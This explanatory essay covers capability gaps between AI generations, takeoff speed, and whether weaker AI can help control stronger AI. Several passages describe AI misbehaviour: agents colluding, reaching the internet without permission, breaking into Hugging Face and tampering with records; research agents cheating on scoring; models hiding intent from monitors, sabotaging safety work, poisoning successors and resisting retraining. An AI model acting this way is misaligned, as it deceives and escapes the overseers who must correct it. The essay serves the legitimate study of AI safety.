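# How capability gaps between AI generations affect takeoff speed and human control

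## What capability gaps and takeoff speed mean

AI developers replace their models every few months, and people may have to use each generation to help oversee the next. A generation here is a model or model family that is clearly more capable than its developer's previous one. A capability gap is the difference in ability between two AI systems, or between a stronger system and the people and weaker AI trying to control it. Takeoff speed is how fast AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Both affect whether people using the previous generation could stop the newest AI if it turned against its makers.

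The question is about last year's AI because the newest model is the one under suspicion. A developer that distrusts a model gains little by using a second copy to monitor it, since both copies share any flaws from training. The developer is left with human-aided defence, in which people work with weaker AI systems to oversee, contain or resist a stronger one. Some people inside the largest AI companies already doubt that they can do this. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources, who described the two companies' strongest internal models as very hard, perhaps impossible, to contain in tests. The sources are anonymous and gave no measurements, and they disagree about whether the problem can be fixed.

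### Why AI comes in generations

Ability rises in steps because of how developers make models. The first and usually longest stage is pretraining, in which a program adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model predicts the next piece of text well across an enormous body of writing. This can take months on many thousands of specialised chips. Developers then make the model useful by training it on examples of good answers and by applying reinforcement learning, in which the model tries things out and earns rewards for passing tests. Mills adds that more capable models also get better at collecting the reward by cheating. Running a finished model takes far less computing power than training it, so the developer can run a great many copies at once. The weights mostly stay fixed during use, so the model's ability does not rise steadily from day to day. Ability rises when the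 developer replaces the weights with a new set.

A new round of pretraining usually starts a new generation of models. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. This delayed the whole step to the next generation. Further training on the same base model produces smaller steps, which make generations harder to count. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Google released four models under the Gemini 4 name in the autumn of 2026. Whether they count as one generation or four depends on how much better each was than its predecessor, which can't be determined from a version number.

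### Four different gaps

People use the word "gap" for at least four distances and often mistake an argument about one for an argument about another.

The gap between a developer's successive models matters most inside the company. Staff test a new model before anyone outside has seen it, when the strongest AI they have reason to trust is its predecessor. The predecessor can probably follow most of what the new model does if the gap is small, but if the gap is large, it may be evaluating work it cannot understand.

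The gap between a developer's internal models and its released ones affects outsiders, because governments, security firms and independent researchers have to defend themselves with the AI they can get. Mills's sources put the unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI far ahead of anything on sale. An Anthropic mathematician used one of them, a research version of the company's model Claude, to prove the Riemann hypothesis. *Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay that builds on the fictional scenario *AI 2027*, argues that keeping such models internal isn't necessarily safer, because the decisive events may happen before any release. In the scenario, an internal system called Agent-4 takes over all of its company's AI research in late 2027 and builds a successor, Agent-5, with goals its makers did not intend. By December, company and government leaders defer to Agent-5, though a descendant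 of it doesn't kill people off until 2030. The scenario is not evidence that events will happen this way, but it shows how a safety check at public release could come too late.

Another gap is the one between rival developers. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in November 2026 that a few months at most usually separate the top American companies, and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to twelve months, as Freedom Bunker reported. This gap determines whether another developer's AI could check a rogue system, and how long a cautious developer can wait before a less cautious one passes it. It doesn't measure how well people can control any of the systems, since two companies could have equally capable models that nobody can oversee.

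The fourth gap, between a stronger AI and the people plus weaker AI facing it, is the one that matters in practice. The defenders have advantages that a model's test scores don't measure. They own the chips and can switch them off. They can also read logs, run thousands of copies of the weaker model, and practise against an attack many times before it happens. But people are slow, and they may have to stop every attack because a single success could be enough. This gap can therefore be narrower or wider than the gap between the two models. Much of the disagreement is about how much the defenders' advantages help.

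### Pace and lag

A simple relation connects these gaps to the speed of AI progress:

capability gap = pace of progress × lag

Lag is how far behind the defender is in calendar time. Pace is how much progress the leading AI makes in a month, with the normal pace set at 1. The gap is pace times lag, measured in months of normal progress. If the defender is three months behind, the gap is three at the normal pace (1 × 3) and six if the pace doubles (2 × 3), even though the defender still gets each model exactly three months late. To keep the gap at three after the pace doubles, the defender would have to cut the lag to a month and a half.

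If the pace changes during the lag, the relevant figure is the average pace over the lag. For example, if the pace doubles from 1 to 2 halfway through a three-month lag, the defender faces 1.5 months of progress in the first half and 3 months in the second, for a total of 4.5 months.

The relation works differently for successive models because the developer chooses the lag, which is the time between one model and the next. Suppose a developer produces a new generation every six months, so each is ahead of the last by six months of progress at the normal pace. If the pace doubles and the schedule stays the same, the gap grows to twelve months of normal progress. If the developer instead produces a generation every three months, the gap stays at six, but staff have half as long to test each model. Faster progress can therefore leave the gap between successive models unchanged while doubling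 the gap between the newest model and outside defenders whose delay is fixed.

Amodei's figures show that the same arithmetic applies between rivals. If the pace of progress doubled, a developer six to twelve months behind would trail by what was previously twelve to twenty-four months' worth of progress. If a company with a three-month lead waits six weeks while its rival carries on, it loses about half its lead, which helps to explain why Amodei called Anthropic's six-week delay very substantial.

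Slowing the pace of AI progress or shortening the lag can narrow a gap. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that AI had been advancing "drastically fast" since about the summer, and that developers should slow down enough for work on preventing risks to keep up. Giving defenders earlier access to new models can shorten the lag.

The relation measures a gap in months of progress, but a month of progress does not always add the same amount of capability. Six months of progress might make a model slightly better at writing reports or enable it to break out of the computer system that holds it. The relation also leaves out what people add to the weaker side. Determining whether a given gap is enough to defeat a defence therefore requires other evidence.

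### Speed and continuity

Takeoff speed is how fast AI improves once it reaches human level, which is separate from when it gets there. AI might reach human level soon and then improve slowly, or reach it late and then improve quickly. Speed is also separate from continuity, which depends on how much better each system is than the last. In a continuous takeoff, each system is only somewhat better than the one before, even if little time passes between them. CeSIA's *Takeoff*, a chapter of an AI safety textbook, calls continuity a measure of surprise and says people often use "fast takeoff" and "discontinuous takeoff" interchangeably.

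Two made-up paths show why they do not. Imagine a scale on which 0 is roughly human-level ability and 100 is far beyond it.

- On a fast, continuous path, a developer brings out a model every week, each 2 points better than the last, and reaches 100 in fifty weeks.
- On a slow path with one jump, it brings out a model every year. Ten of them gain 2 points each, the eleventh gains 60, and ten more gain 2 each. The climb takes twenty-one years.

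On the fast path, a defender using the previous model is never more than 2 points behind but has only a week to check each new model. On the slow path, the defender has a year to prepare for each model but is still 60 points behind when the eleventh arrives. The fast path is worse for people using last year's AI, because their model is 100 points behind by the end, even though no single step was larger than 2 points.

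CeSIA describes a fast takeoff as one in which the growth rate itself increases, so that ability doubles in a year, then in a month, then in a week. Such a curve is still smooth, and somebody who knew its shape could predict the next model's ability from the last few. The textbook's example of a real jump is the atomic bomb, which was a sudden departure from earlier explosives, whereas computer chips improved fairly steadily. Jumps like the atomic bomb have been rare in the history of technology, which is some reason to expect AI progress to be continuous. But their rarity is weak evidence about speed, because a steady trend can also be steep.

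### Good, Bostrom and Christiano

The idea of a runaway takeoff is much older than language models. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

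Researchers now use the term "recursive self-improvement" for the loop in this argument, in which AI systems repeatedly do the research that produces better AI systems. An intelligence explosion is the sharp acceleration that may result, with years of advances happening in months or less. Good's argument doesn't establish how fast the machines would improve. If each machine improves on its predecessor by less than the one before did, or if each round takes longer, the loop would continue without an explosion. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that an explosion is likely, acknowledges in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that many people have questioned Good's conclusion. He treats the question as one of growth rates, asking how much more intelligence a machine gains when it applies a given amount of intelligence to improving itself.

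In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom classifies takeoffs by how long it takes to get from human-level AI to superintelligence. A fast takeoff takes minutes to days, a moderate one months to years, and a slow one decades to centuries. The research group AI Impacts finds these ranges consistent with common usage but notes that the criteria for whether a takeoff has occurred are ambiguous. The same lag matters more in a faster takeoff. A defender three months behind is still using AI from before the takeoff began if it lasts days, but has missed very little if it lasts decades.

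In 2018, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed a test that uses the economy instead. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it doubles over any one-year period. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 per cent a year, while at the recent rate of about 3 per cent it takes more than twenty years. Christiano's slow takeoff would still be the fastest economic change in history, and one that lasted a few years would count as moderate on Bostrom's scale.

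These competing terms have caused confusion. *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* argues that readers take "slow" to mean more time, and recommends "smooth" and "sharp" instead. The objection is well founded, because on a smooth path weaker AI speeds up research before human-level AI exists. Human-level AI may well arrive sooner that way than if little happened until a sudden breakthrough.

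Bostrom's and Christiano's measures can also give different answers about the same events. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, point out that this happens if AI improves quickly inside laboratories before companies put it to use. Ability would then rise sharply while economic output barely changed. The gap between internal and released models is a sign of this, and when it is wide, economic statistics give poor warning of rapid progress. Bostrom's measure suits a question about defence better because it tracks ability directly, but outsiders can apply it only if the companies tell them what their internal models can do.

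### Three positions

There are three broad views on whether people with an older generation of AI could stop a newer one. The first is that they could not, because AI that improves AI will create a capability gap too large for people and their older systems to overcome. The second is that each generation can help control the next, as long as every step is small enough for the older system to check the newer one. The third is that people with weaker AI can match a stronger AI, because the outcome of a contest depends on resources, numbers and control of the physical world as well as on intelligence.

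## The view that AI will outrun any defence

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the best-known case that people could not control a much stronger AI with the help of weaker ones. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in California, and Soares leads it. They present the case to a general audience in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). According to *Book Review* (2025), an assessment on the forum LessWrong, the title means that everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence using methods close to today's while the world is much as it is now. Yudkowsky and Soares mean this literally. The reviewer agrees but would add "probably" before "dies", and much of the dispute about the book is over that word.

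MIRI had lost hope well before the book. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) recounts that Yudkowsky announced a new strategy of "death with dignity" on 1 April 2022, ostensibly as a joke. He wrote that humanity was obviously not going to solve alignment, the problem of making an AI want what its makers intend.

### The steps of the argument

In 2008 Yudkowsky mostly argued that an AI could improve itself very quickly. The 2025 book is more about why safety methods would fail on the first AI strong enough to win. The combined case has six steps.

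1. Developers can't reliably choose an AI's goals, so a new model may want things its makers don't.
2. A small change in how a mind works can greatly change what it is able to do.
3. Steady improvement in AI can therefore hide an abrupt change in its real power.
4. AI that does AI research can speed up its own improvement, which leaves people less time to react.
5. People can test safety methods only on AIs too weak to defeat them, but the methods have to work the first time on an AI that could.
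6. Weaker AIs can't make up the difference. The ones people can trust are too weak to help, and the ones strong enough to help may side with the stronger system.

Only the claim that AI will speed up its own improvement is a prediction of a fast takeoff. The claims about small changes and hidden power require jumps in ability, which could also happen in a slow takeoff. The claim about goals requires neither a fast takeoff nor jumps in ability. Yudkowsky thinks the problems with the first try and with weaker helpers arise at any speed, while his critics think several years with roughly human-level AI would make both much easier to solve.

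The claim about goals rests on a comparison with evolution. Natural selection favoured people who ate well and had children, but people invented calorie-free sweeteners and birth control. Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to miss its target similarly and leave an AI with goals that don't require people. The philosopher William MacAskill objects that developers have tools that evolution lacked. They can watch a model in many situations they choose, examine its internal workings and train it away from seeking power. Defenders of the book answer that some flaws would appear only after an AI had reflected for a long time or built other AIs. Nobody can yet rule this out, so it makes sense to ask whether people could stop a new model that turned out to be hostile.

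### Chimpanzees and humans

Yudkowsky's main evidence that small changes can matter so much is the difference between chimpanzees and humans. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated it in an online exchange about Christiano's 2018 essay on takeoff speeds. Yudkowsky wrote that chimpanzees have at least 95 per cent of the human brain's machinery but less than 10 per cent of humanity's effect on the world. He measured neither figure, but the contrast is real. Evolution added a modest number of genes, and a brain shaped for chipping stone axes and outwitting rivals turned out to be able to build nuclear power stations. If AI development has similar steps, a slight change to a model could produce one that its predecessor could not follow.

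Christiano objected that evolution selected chimpanzees for survival and reproduction, not usefulness, and that an ability can change abruptly when nothing is selecting for it. AI developers, by contrast, work directly on making their models useful. If general reasoning is as valuable as Yudkowsky thinks, they will build even a slow, expensive version as soon as they can, and then improve it.

Yudkowsky conceded that this should change the shape of the curve somewhat. But he thought the human case still shows that small, powerful changes exist, and that developers could come across one. He also complained that Christiano treated smooth progress as the default without describing the curve that would produce it. Yudkowsky had asked each side for such a curve in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), so that the history of human evolution, computer chips and chess programs could rule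 some out.

Human evolution is a single case, so it shows that a jump is possible but not that one is likely. Language models have so far developed more as Christiano expected. In 2021 he predicted that coding assistants would start out poor, improve gradually, and speed up programming considerably before anything drastic happened, and they did improve roughly that way. Yudkowsky had expected AI to pass quickly from the level of a village idiot to that of Einstein, because he thought the gap between them was small. The AI safety researcher Jeffrey Ladish, quoted in the blogger Zvi's *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), calls this view understandable at the time but quite wrong. Zvi thinks it was more right than wrong, because AI will probably spend years in that range rather than decades.

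### One leader or many contributors

The economist Robin Hanson doubted that any one AI could pull far ahead of the rest. He and Yudkowsky debated in blog posts in late 2008, and in person in 2011, whether a generally intelligent AI could improve itself very quickly, which they called "foom". Yudkowsky thought a few deep insights might give one project a system that could redesign itself and leave everyone else behind. Hanson replied that most progress consists of many small improvements by many people and firms, who trade with one another and copy what works. He argued that an AI would likewise depend on a large stock of tools and knowledge that no single project could build alone. If Hanson is right, defenders should usually have AI nearly as good as the attacker's.

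By 2021 Yudkowsky thought Hanson had been refuted. He pointed to three systems: AlphaGo, a DeepMind program that beat the world's best Go players; GPT-3, a language model that could do many tasks it had not been specifically trained for; and AlphaFold 2, which predicted the shapes of proteins far better than specialists in the field had expected. He said he had been wrong too, because events had gone even further from Hanson's view than he had predicted.

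The evidence since then is mixed. Single general models now do work that Hanson expected to require many specialised tools, which favours Yudkowsky. But Amodei estimates that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, which is closer to Hanson's picture. The 2025 version of the argument doesn't depend on a single leader. Zvi reports that Max Harms, a MIRI researcher, thinks several equally powerful AIs would make things more dangerous, because their developers would have less margin for error and less room to invest in safety.

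### Steady progress and sudden effects

Christiano's case for gradual change is partly economic. He argued that if a company could raise a given sum to train an AI that could take over the world, somebody would have found it worthwhile six months earlier to raise half as much for an AI that could merely transform it. People would therefore have experience with very powerful AI before they faced anything stronger. Yudkowsky replied that having most of a technology does not necessarily produce most of its effect, and asked which earlier company had 95 per cent of the ideas behind Amazon and now has a tenth of its market value.

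Yudkowsky's clearest example is a nuclear reactor. Each atom that splits releases neutrons, some of which split other atoms, and the multiplication factor is the average number of new splits that each split causes. If the factor is 0.999, the reaction shrinks to about 1/22,000 of its original size after 10,000 rounds. If it is 1.001, the reaction grows about 22,000-fold. Christiano had argued that AI which is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI which is great at it. Yudkowsky answered that the mediocre kind might come only a month before, or even an hour, because a tiny improvement could carry the process past a threshold like the one in the reactor.

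The example does not show how much warning people would get. At a factor of 1.001, the reaction takes about 693 rounds to double. That is less than a second if each round takes a thousandth of a second, but almost 58 years if each takes a month. A threshold produces a sudden explosion only if the rounds are short or each one brings a large gain. Christiano also expects acceleration, but he thinks that when AI first matches people's contribution to a field, it will take about a year, not weeks, to become twice as useful. Later doublings in the speed of AI research might take six months and then three.

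Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagreed about how often AI research had already produced jumps. Yudkowsky's favourite example was AlphaGo, which added little to existing techniques and yet broke the trend in how well programs played Go. When the two returned to the subject a few days later with the forecaster Ajeya Cotra, Christiano still thought Yudkowsky was overestimating the jump. He attributed much of the progress to DeepMind's replacing lone programmers with a large team, and he expected smoother progress in fields where companies already spend heavily. In Christiano and Yudkowsky (2021), Yudkowsky offered a counterexample from Atari video games, where DeepMind had already made a substantial effort. A program called EfficientZero had reportedly learned to play them from only 100,000 frames. Researchers can measure whether abilities arrive suddenly while scores rise smoothly.

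Yudkowsky has another example that doesn't depend on self-improvement. In it, AIs gradually get better at hiding the meaning of their actions from the people running them. An AI that can hide 95 per cent of it has good reason to behave, because its operators would probably catch it if it didn't, but one that expects to hide everything can misbehave. The behaviour therefore changes suddenly even though the skill improves gradually. Until then, the operators see a model that avoids whatever they consider bad, and they may find this reassuring. Some AIs might misjudge their chances and act too early, which would give people a warning, but nobody can count on that. This problem could arise in a takeoff of any speed.

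### The first critical try

MIRI's essay *The Problem* (2025) argues that many of the faults that matter in a superintelligence will not appear in AIs too weak to be dangerous. Developers would then have to get the solution right on the first critical try, meaning the first time a failure could be fatal. Yudkowsky compares this to raising a dragon in a city. The owner can learn a lot from a young dragon, but can't find out whether those lessons apply to an adult until it is strong enough to burn the city down. He thinks it makes no difference whether the dragon grows up in a day or a decade, or whether there are a hundred dragons with different owners.

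Christiano agrees that developers must get the first critical try right, but rejects the claim that they can learn nothing about alignment from earlier experiments and failures. Zvi clarifies that Yudkowsky and Soares do expect people to learn a lot from weaker AIs, but nowhere near enough. The disagreement is therefore about how different the first dangerous AI will be from the last safe one, so the capability gap between successive generations matters a lot.

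Yudkowsky has illustrated his pessimism with made-up numbers. In his example, two dozen things change between AIs that can't win and AIs that can. Developers see early signs of twelve, and they foresee and test for another six. The last six surprise them and cause a third of their safety methods to fail, and everyone dies. One critic replied that losing a third of the methods need not be fatal if they back each other up. If six methods each have an independent one-in-three chance of failing, and all six have to work, the chance of success is (2/3)⁶, or about 9 per cent. If only one has to work, as when any of six monitors can trigger a shutdown, the chance is 1 − (1/3)⁶, or about 99.9 per cent. But real monitors would not fail independently, because a clever AI would look for a plan that got past all of them.

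Safety can also fail abruptly in ordinary engineering. A participant in *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?*, an online debate about the book, gives the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke up in 1986 after cold seals in a booster rocket failed to hold back hot gas. The failure was abrupt because the seals could only hold or fail. Another participant replies that this shows only that AI safety might fail in the same way, while the book's argument requires such a failure to be almost certain.

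Buck Shlegeris, who leads the AI safety group Redwood Research, gives a more specific reply in *I enjoyed most of IABIED* (2025). He praises the book's basic case but says it leaves crucial counterarguments unanswered. One of his counterarguments is that an AI must want to overthrow people as well as be able to, and the desire and the ability may emerge at very different levels of capability. If AIs start plotting long before they could succeed, developers can catch them and try out remedies. If the ability comes long before the plotting, people will have very capable helpers that are not hostile.

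The worst case for Shlegeris is that both happen at nearly the same capability level. A large gap between generations makes this more likely, because a single new model could pass both thresholds. Yudkowsky doubts that the important changes will arrive one at a time, with people fixing each problem before the next appears. Some who agree with him add that an AI capable of taking over could probably tell a real opportunity from a staged one, so its good behaviour in tests would be weak evidence of safety.

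### Whether gradual progress would help

In *More Was Possible* (2025), a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for Asterisk, Clara Collier criticised the book for relying on a sudden intelligence explosion. Harms replied in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025) that the book's argument doesn't need one. In the comments on that reply, Collier withdrew her wording but maintained that the book needs a radical break between the first dangerous AI and earlier systems.

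Much of their dispute is about a story in the book. A company called Galvanic leaves its new model, Sable, to think for sixteen hours overnight. Sable works out how to get around its training and escape, and within months it can take over the world. Three technical advances separate it from earlier models, including the ability to do much more thinking in parallel and to reason in long lists of numbers instead of English. As its way of thinking changes, Galvanic's alarms stop recognising dangerous thoughts. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to an alarm that reacts to talk of gods throwing lightning bolts but misses talk of electricity. As a real precedent, they cite chatbots that companies had trained in English to refuse requests for methamphetamine recipes. In 2024, users found that asking in Portuguese helped them get past the refusals.

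Collier reads the Sable story as one about an AI that wakes up with new abilities and desires. A defender of the book pointed out that, in the story as in reality, models had been thinking about how to avoid retraining since 2024, and Sable is just the first able to carry out such a plan. Sable doesn't go through runaway self-improvement, so Harms is right about the intelligence explosion. But Collier is right that one new model becomes both much more capable and much harder to monitor. People relying on the previous model would find that combination especially hard to handle.

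MacAskill also criticised the book for relying on a sudden jump in ability, though he forecasts fairly fast progress himself. In a comment on *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he guesses that once AI does all AI research, it will make three to five years of progress in one year. A defender six months behind would then be behind by what used to be eighteen to thirty months of progress. He puts the probability of a much larger explosion at 10 to 20 per cent.

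He objects to Yudkowsky and Soares's certainty that today's safety work is insufficient. People might have help from human-level AI, and they might gain time by containing untrustworthy models or making deals with them. Another commenter asked instead why anyone should be confident that all this will be enough. That is a strong reason for caution when the stakes are so high, but it doesn't show that every defence will fail. Zvi, whose view is closer to Yudkowsky's, thinks that even the current "slow" progress is fast enough to leave people with effectively one chance, though with many clear warnings before it.

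### Weaker AI as an ally

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that weaker AI can help much. They think an AI weak enough to be safe can't do the hardest work, such as finding a reliable way to give a superintelligence the right goals. An AI that could do this would be so capable that people would first need to be sure of its own goals. People would also struggle to check its answers, because they couldn't solve the problem themselves.

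The previous generation may also be disloyal. The same developer made it and its successor by similar methods, so they could share some faults. If its goals differ from its makers', it might expect to gain more from its successor's revolt than from serving people, and so choose not to report suspicious behaviour. Because each AI's choice would depend on what it expected the others to do, many could change sides at once, without any gradual rise in disloyalty for people to notice. Yudkowsky also expects sufficiently advanced AIs to be able to cooperate by reasoning about each other's code to predict whether the other would keep a bargain.

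However, similar origins do not guarantee an alliance. The successor's goals might differ from the older model's as much as from people's, and after winning it would no longer need the older model's help. An older model that understood this could have good reason to report the successor. Whether AIs would cooperate against people therefore depends on their goals and whether they can trust each other, as well as on their capabilities.

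Whether defences can keep up with AI depends most on takeoff speed. Shlegeris argues that if AIs stay near human level for a few years, people could use them for safety research, study any that misbehave, and give them sensitive jobs that they wouldn't trust a superintelligence to do. The proposal to have each generation help align the next relies on such a period. If the period lasted only a few weeks, people would have little time to check the AIs' work or act on it.

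Yudkowsky doubts that people would use even a long period well. MIRI (2021) summarises his prediction that governments won't prepare for AI, coordinate around it or otherwise deal with it competently. He and Soares allow that Galvanic might have caught Sable with better monitoring and stopped the run to look for a deeper solution, but they write that another company with fewer precautions would then have gone ahead.

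## The view that each AI generation can help control the next

Yudkowsky and Soares expect weaker AI to fail because they ask it to solve the whole problem of giving a superintelligence the right goals, whereas supporters of bootstrapping ask it only to help control the next generation. In the bootstrapping plan, people study one generation, N, until they know its faults well. They then use many copies of N to test, train and monitor generation N+1, which is only somewhat more capable. If N+1 passes, it helps do the same for N+2. By the time a superintelligence exists, people would have a system almost as capable to help check it, so they would not have to rely on today's tools.

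The plan's main attraction is that the available help can grow along with the problem. Few people do safety research, and a developer can't double their number in a week, but it can double the number of copies of a model by running it on more chips.

### Slightly worse versions come first

The plan needs generation N to be close in capability to N+1, and Christiano's 2018 essay on takeoff speeds gives the main reason to expect this. He argued that a slightly worse version of almost anything is easier to build than the thing itself, so if many people want the thing and the worse version is nearly as useful, somebody will build the worse version first. Developers also trade generality against speed and cost, and they keep choosing the most useful mix. Christiano therefore expected usefulness to rise without large jumps.

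Weaker AI would therefore change the world radically before anyone built an AI that could take it over, and people would have time to try different approaches to safety. Christiano still worried that the whole process might last only a few years, and that people could easily fail unless they prepared in advance.

Yudkowsky's objection that having most of a technology may produce little of its effect applies here too. In one of his examples, the first AlphaFold led directly to AlphaFold 2, but only AlphaFold 2 was good enough to start replacing other ways of working out a protein's shape. Oversight could have a similar threshold. N might be only slightly worse than N+1 at most tasks and still be unable to understand the one piece of work that matters.

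### What supporters say

OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team in 2023 to pursue this idea. Joe Carlsmith's *AI for AI safety* (2025) quotes the team's goal of building "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher". The team planned to run this system with vast amounts of computing power and use it to align superintelligence step by step. The team no longer exists, but OpenAI still gives the same reason for automating research, writing in September 2026 that "an automated AI researcher can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher". Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote on OpenAI's website that the company could make its models better at mathematics research but doesn't prioritise this, because self-improvement and automated alignment research are more urgent.

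Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic describe a more limited handover in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026). They write that the field has far more promising ideas than people to work on them, and they want AI to take over the well-specified problems so that people can work on vague and risky ones.

Carlsmith gives the fullest argument for relying on AI in this way. He describes two feedback loops. In one, better AI speeds up the development of more capable AI. In the other, AI that people can use safely helps them make the next AI safe, judge how dangerous it is, and hold back when necessary. He thinks that if only the first loop benefits from AI labour, capability will soon outrun control unless developers slow down a great deal. He therefore puts a heavy burden of proof on any strategy that relies only on restraint or on human researchers.

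Carlsmith calls the best time for this work the "sweet spot", when AIs are capable enough to improve safety radically but can't overpower humanity, given the precautions people have taken. He suggests that a developer with a limited ability to pause might do best to pause then, because AI could do useful safety work during the pause. He doesn't consider the argument conclusive, since earlier pauses might make later ones easier. In the "spicy zone" beyond the sweet spot, AIs could take over, and people depend on their choosing not to. Carlsmith isn't sure that the sweet spot exists or would last long enough to matter.

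Some critics think the plan is circular. Carlsmith quotes one group, led by Connor Leahy, who say it has an "ordering error", because people would need aligned AI before they could safely get AI's help with alignment. In their view, "somewhere along the story, alignment gets implicitly solved". The sweet spot is a partial answer. People can use an AI they don't trust if it is too weak to do serious damage. This works for the early generations, but at some point precautions will no longer be enough, and the developer will need a model that really has good goals.

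### The conditions

The plan depends on four conditions at every step:

- The gap between N and N+1 is small enough for people using N to check N+1.
- N is trustworthy, or too weak to do great harm if it isn't.
- People have time to check N+1, and to act on what they find, before N+2 arrives.
- A mistake at one step doesn't carry over into the next.

These are demanding because the plan has many steps. If the steps were independent and each had a 95 per cent chance of success, ten in a row would succeed about 60 per cent of the time (0.95¹⁰). At 99 per cent per step, the figure would be about 90 per cent.

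Supporters think checking is feasible because judging research is usually much easier than producing it. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* offers some support, reporting that the researchers needed far less time to understand and verify their AI's solutions than they would have needed to invent them. They expect this to change if developers reward AI only for results, since it may then produce methods that work but that nobody can follow.

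*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that much of alignment research is already hard to check. For example, there is no answer key for deciding what a set of experiments implies about whether a model is safe, and a human judge's approval doesn't show that the answer is right. Training an AI on such approval could therefore produce research with systematic errors that nobody notices. Even if each result is sound, people could combine the results badly and release a misaligned model. The paper describes two possible approaches. Developers can train AI on easier problems and hope its good work carries over to hard ones, though this is difficult to confirm because nobody can directly grade the work on hard problems. They can also break the hard problems into parts that people can check.

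Trust is a problem even with current models. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2026 incident in which OpenAI gave about 1,200 copies of its internal agents a set of hacking tests to do separately. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with the records of what they had done. A defence that relies on thousands of copies of N needs those copies to report one another, but the agents in this incident cooperated instead.

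Time may also run short because AI might become good at building its successor well before it becomes good at checking it, which Carlsmith calls "uneven capability arrival". Pachocki acknowledges that current training methods improve easily measured abilities faster than hard-to-measure ones. Much of the work of making AI more capable can be scored, whereas judging whether a model is safe often can't.

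### How a bad model could corrupt its successors

Chan and colleagues warn that misaligned systems could "poison" the development of later ones. They don't report an experiment showing this, but it could happen in a bootstrapping plan, where N may write the examples that N+1 learns from, grade its answers, write the training code and design the safety tests. A hostile N could favour answers that reflect its own goals and design tests that miss the resulting faults. N+1 would then look safe to people and to N's other copies. Once N+1 took over the work on N+2, it could do the same, and the only honest generations left for people to consult would be those before N.

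Carlsmith worries about "differential sabotage", in which an AI does good work on capabilities but slightly worse work on safety. The company would see its research speeding up, and might think safety progress was slow because the subject is difficult.

Honest mistakes by N are less dangerous than flawed goals in one respect, because N+1 may find and correct them if it is more capable and well-meaning. A flaw in N's goals is harder to remove, because a successor that inherits it has no reason to report it. The plan can therefore work despite some early incompetence, but probably not despite a hidden conflict of goals.

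People could also lose the ability to notice problems. Chan and colleagues point out that as researchers do less of the work themselves, they lose the chance to spot problems and the expertise to fix them. Keeping older models available and keeping people in practice would help preserve an independent check.

### AI systems as safety researchers

Chan and colleagues cite an April 2026 result from Wen and colleagues as a case of AI producing better solutions than human experts to a safety research problem. The problem was how to train a strong model when the only teacher is a weaker one, which is a small version of the plan to have each AI generation help control the next.

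They used two small open models, one with about 0.5 billion weights as the teacher and one with 4 billion as the student. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. The score was the share of the performance gap that the student recovered:

share recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) ÷ (best possible score − teacher's score)

The "best possible score" is the student's score after training on correct answers. If the teacher gets 60 per cent of the questions right, and the student gets 80 per cent after training on correct answers but 75 per cent after training on the teacher's answers, the student has recovered 0.75 of the gap.

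Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and recovered 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days, proposing ideas, running experiments and sharing findings on a forum. They recovered 0.97, at a cost of about $18,000.

The improvement is large, but the human results came from only two people adjusting existing methods. The agents could also submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, so the final test served partly as practice. On related tasks, they found ways to cheat that none of the researchers had predicted. One was to change a single answer and work out the correct label from whether the score went up. On coding problems, they ran the programs they were supposed to judge and ignored the weak teacher.

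The best method also worked on new sets of mathematics and coding problems, though another good method failed on coding. When the researchers tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's full-scale training system, the score rose by half a point, which could have been chance. They suspect they applied the method badly, but nobody has shown that the agents' methods help with large models.

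The researchers still had one important job, which was to give each agent a different broad direction. Agents did better with these directions, and without them they converged on a few similar ideas. In *Import AI 454*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) calls this the only meaningful part that people played, and asks when machines will be able to choose directions for themselves.

A follow-up in August, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), gives a partial answer. The researchers had AI agents try to reduce ten known faults in small models, including deception and flattery. They also paid 28 experienced safety researchers to propose methods for seven of the faults. For each of the seven, the agents' best method worked better than the best human proposal, and starting the agents from human ideas didn't improve their results. The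 comparison favored the agents, because the people couldn't revise their proposals after seeing results and each winning AI method was the best of roughly 150.

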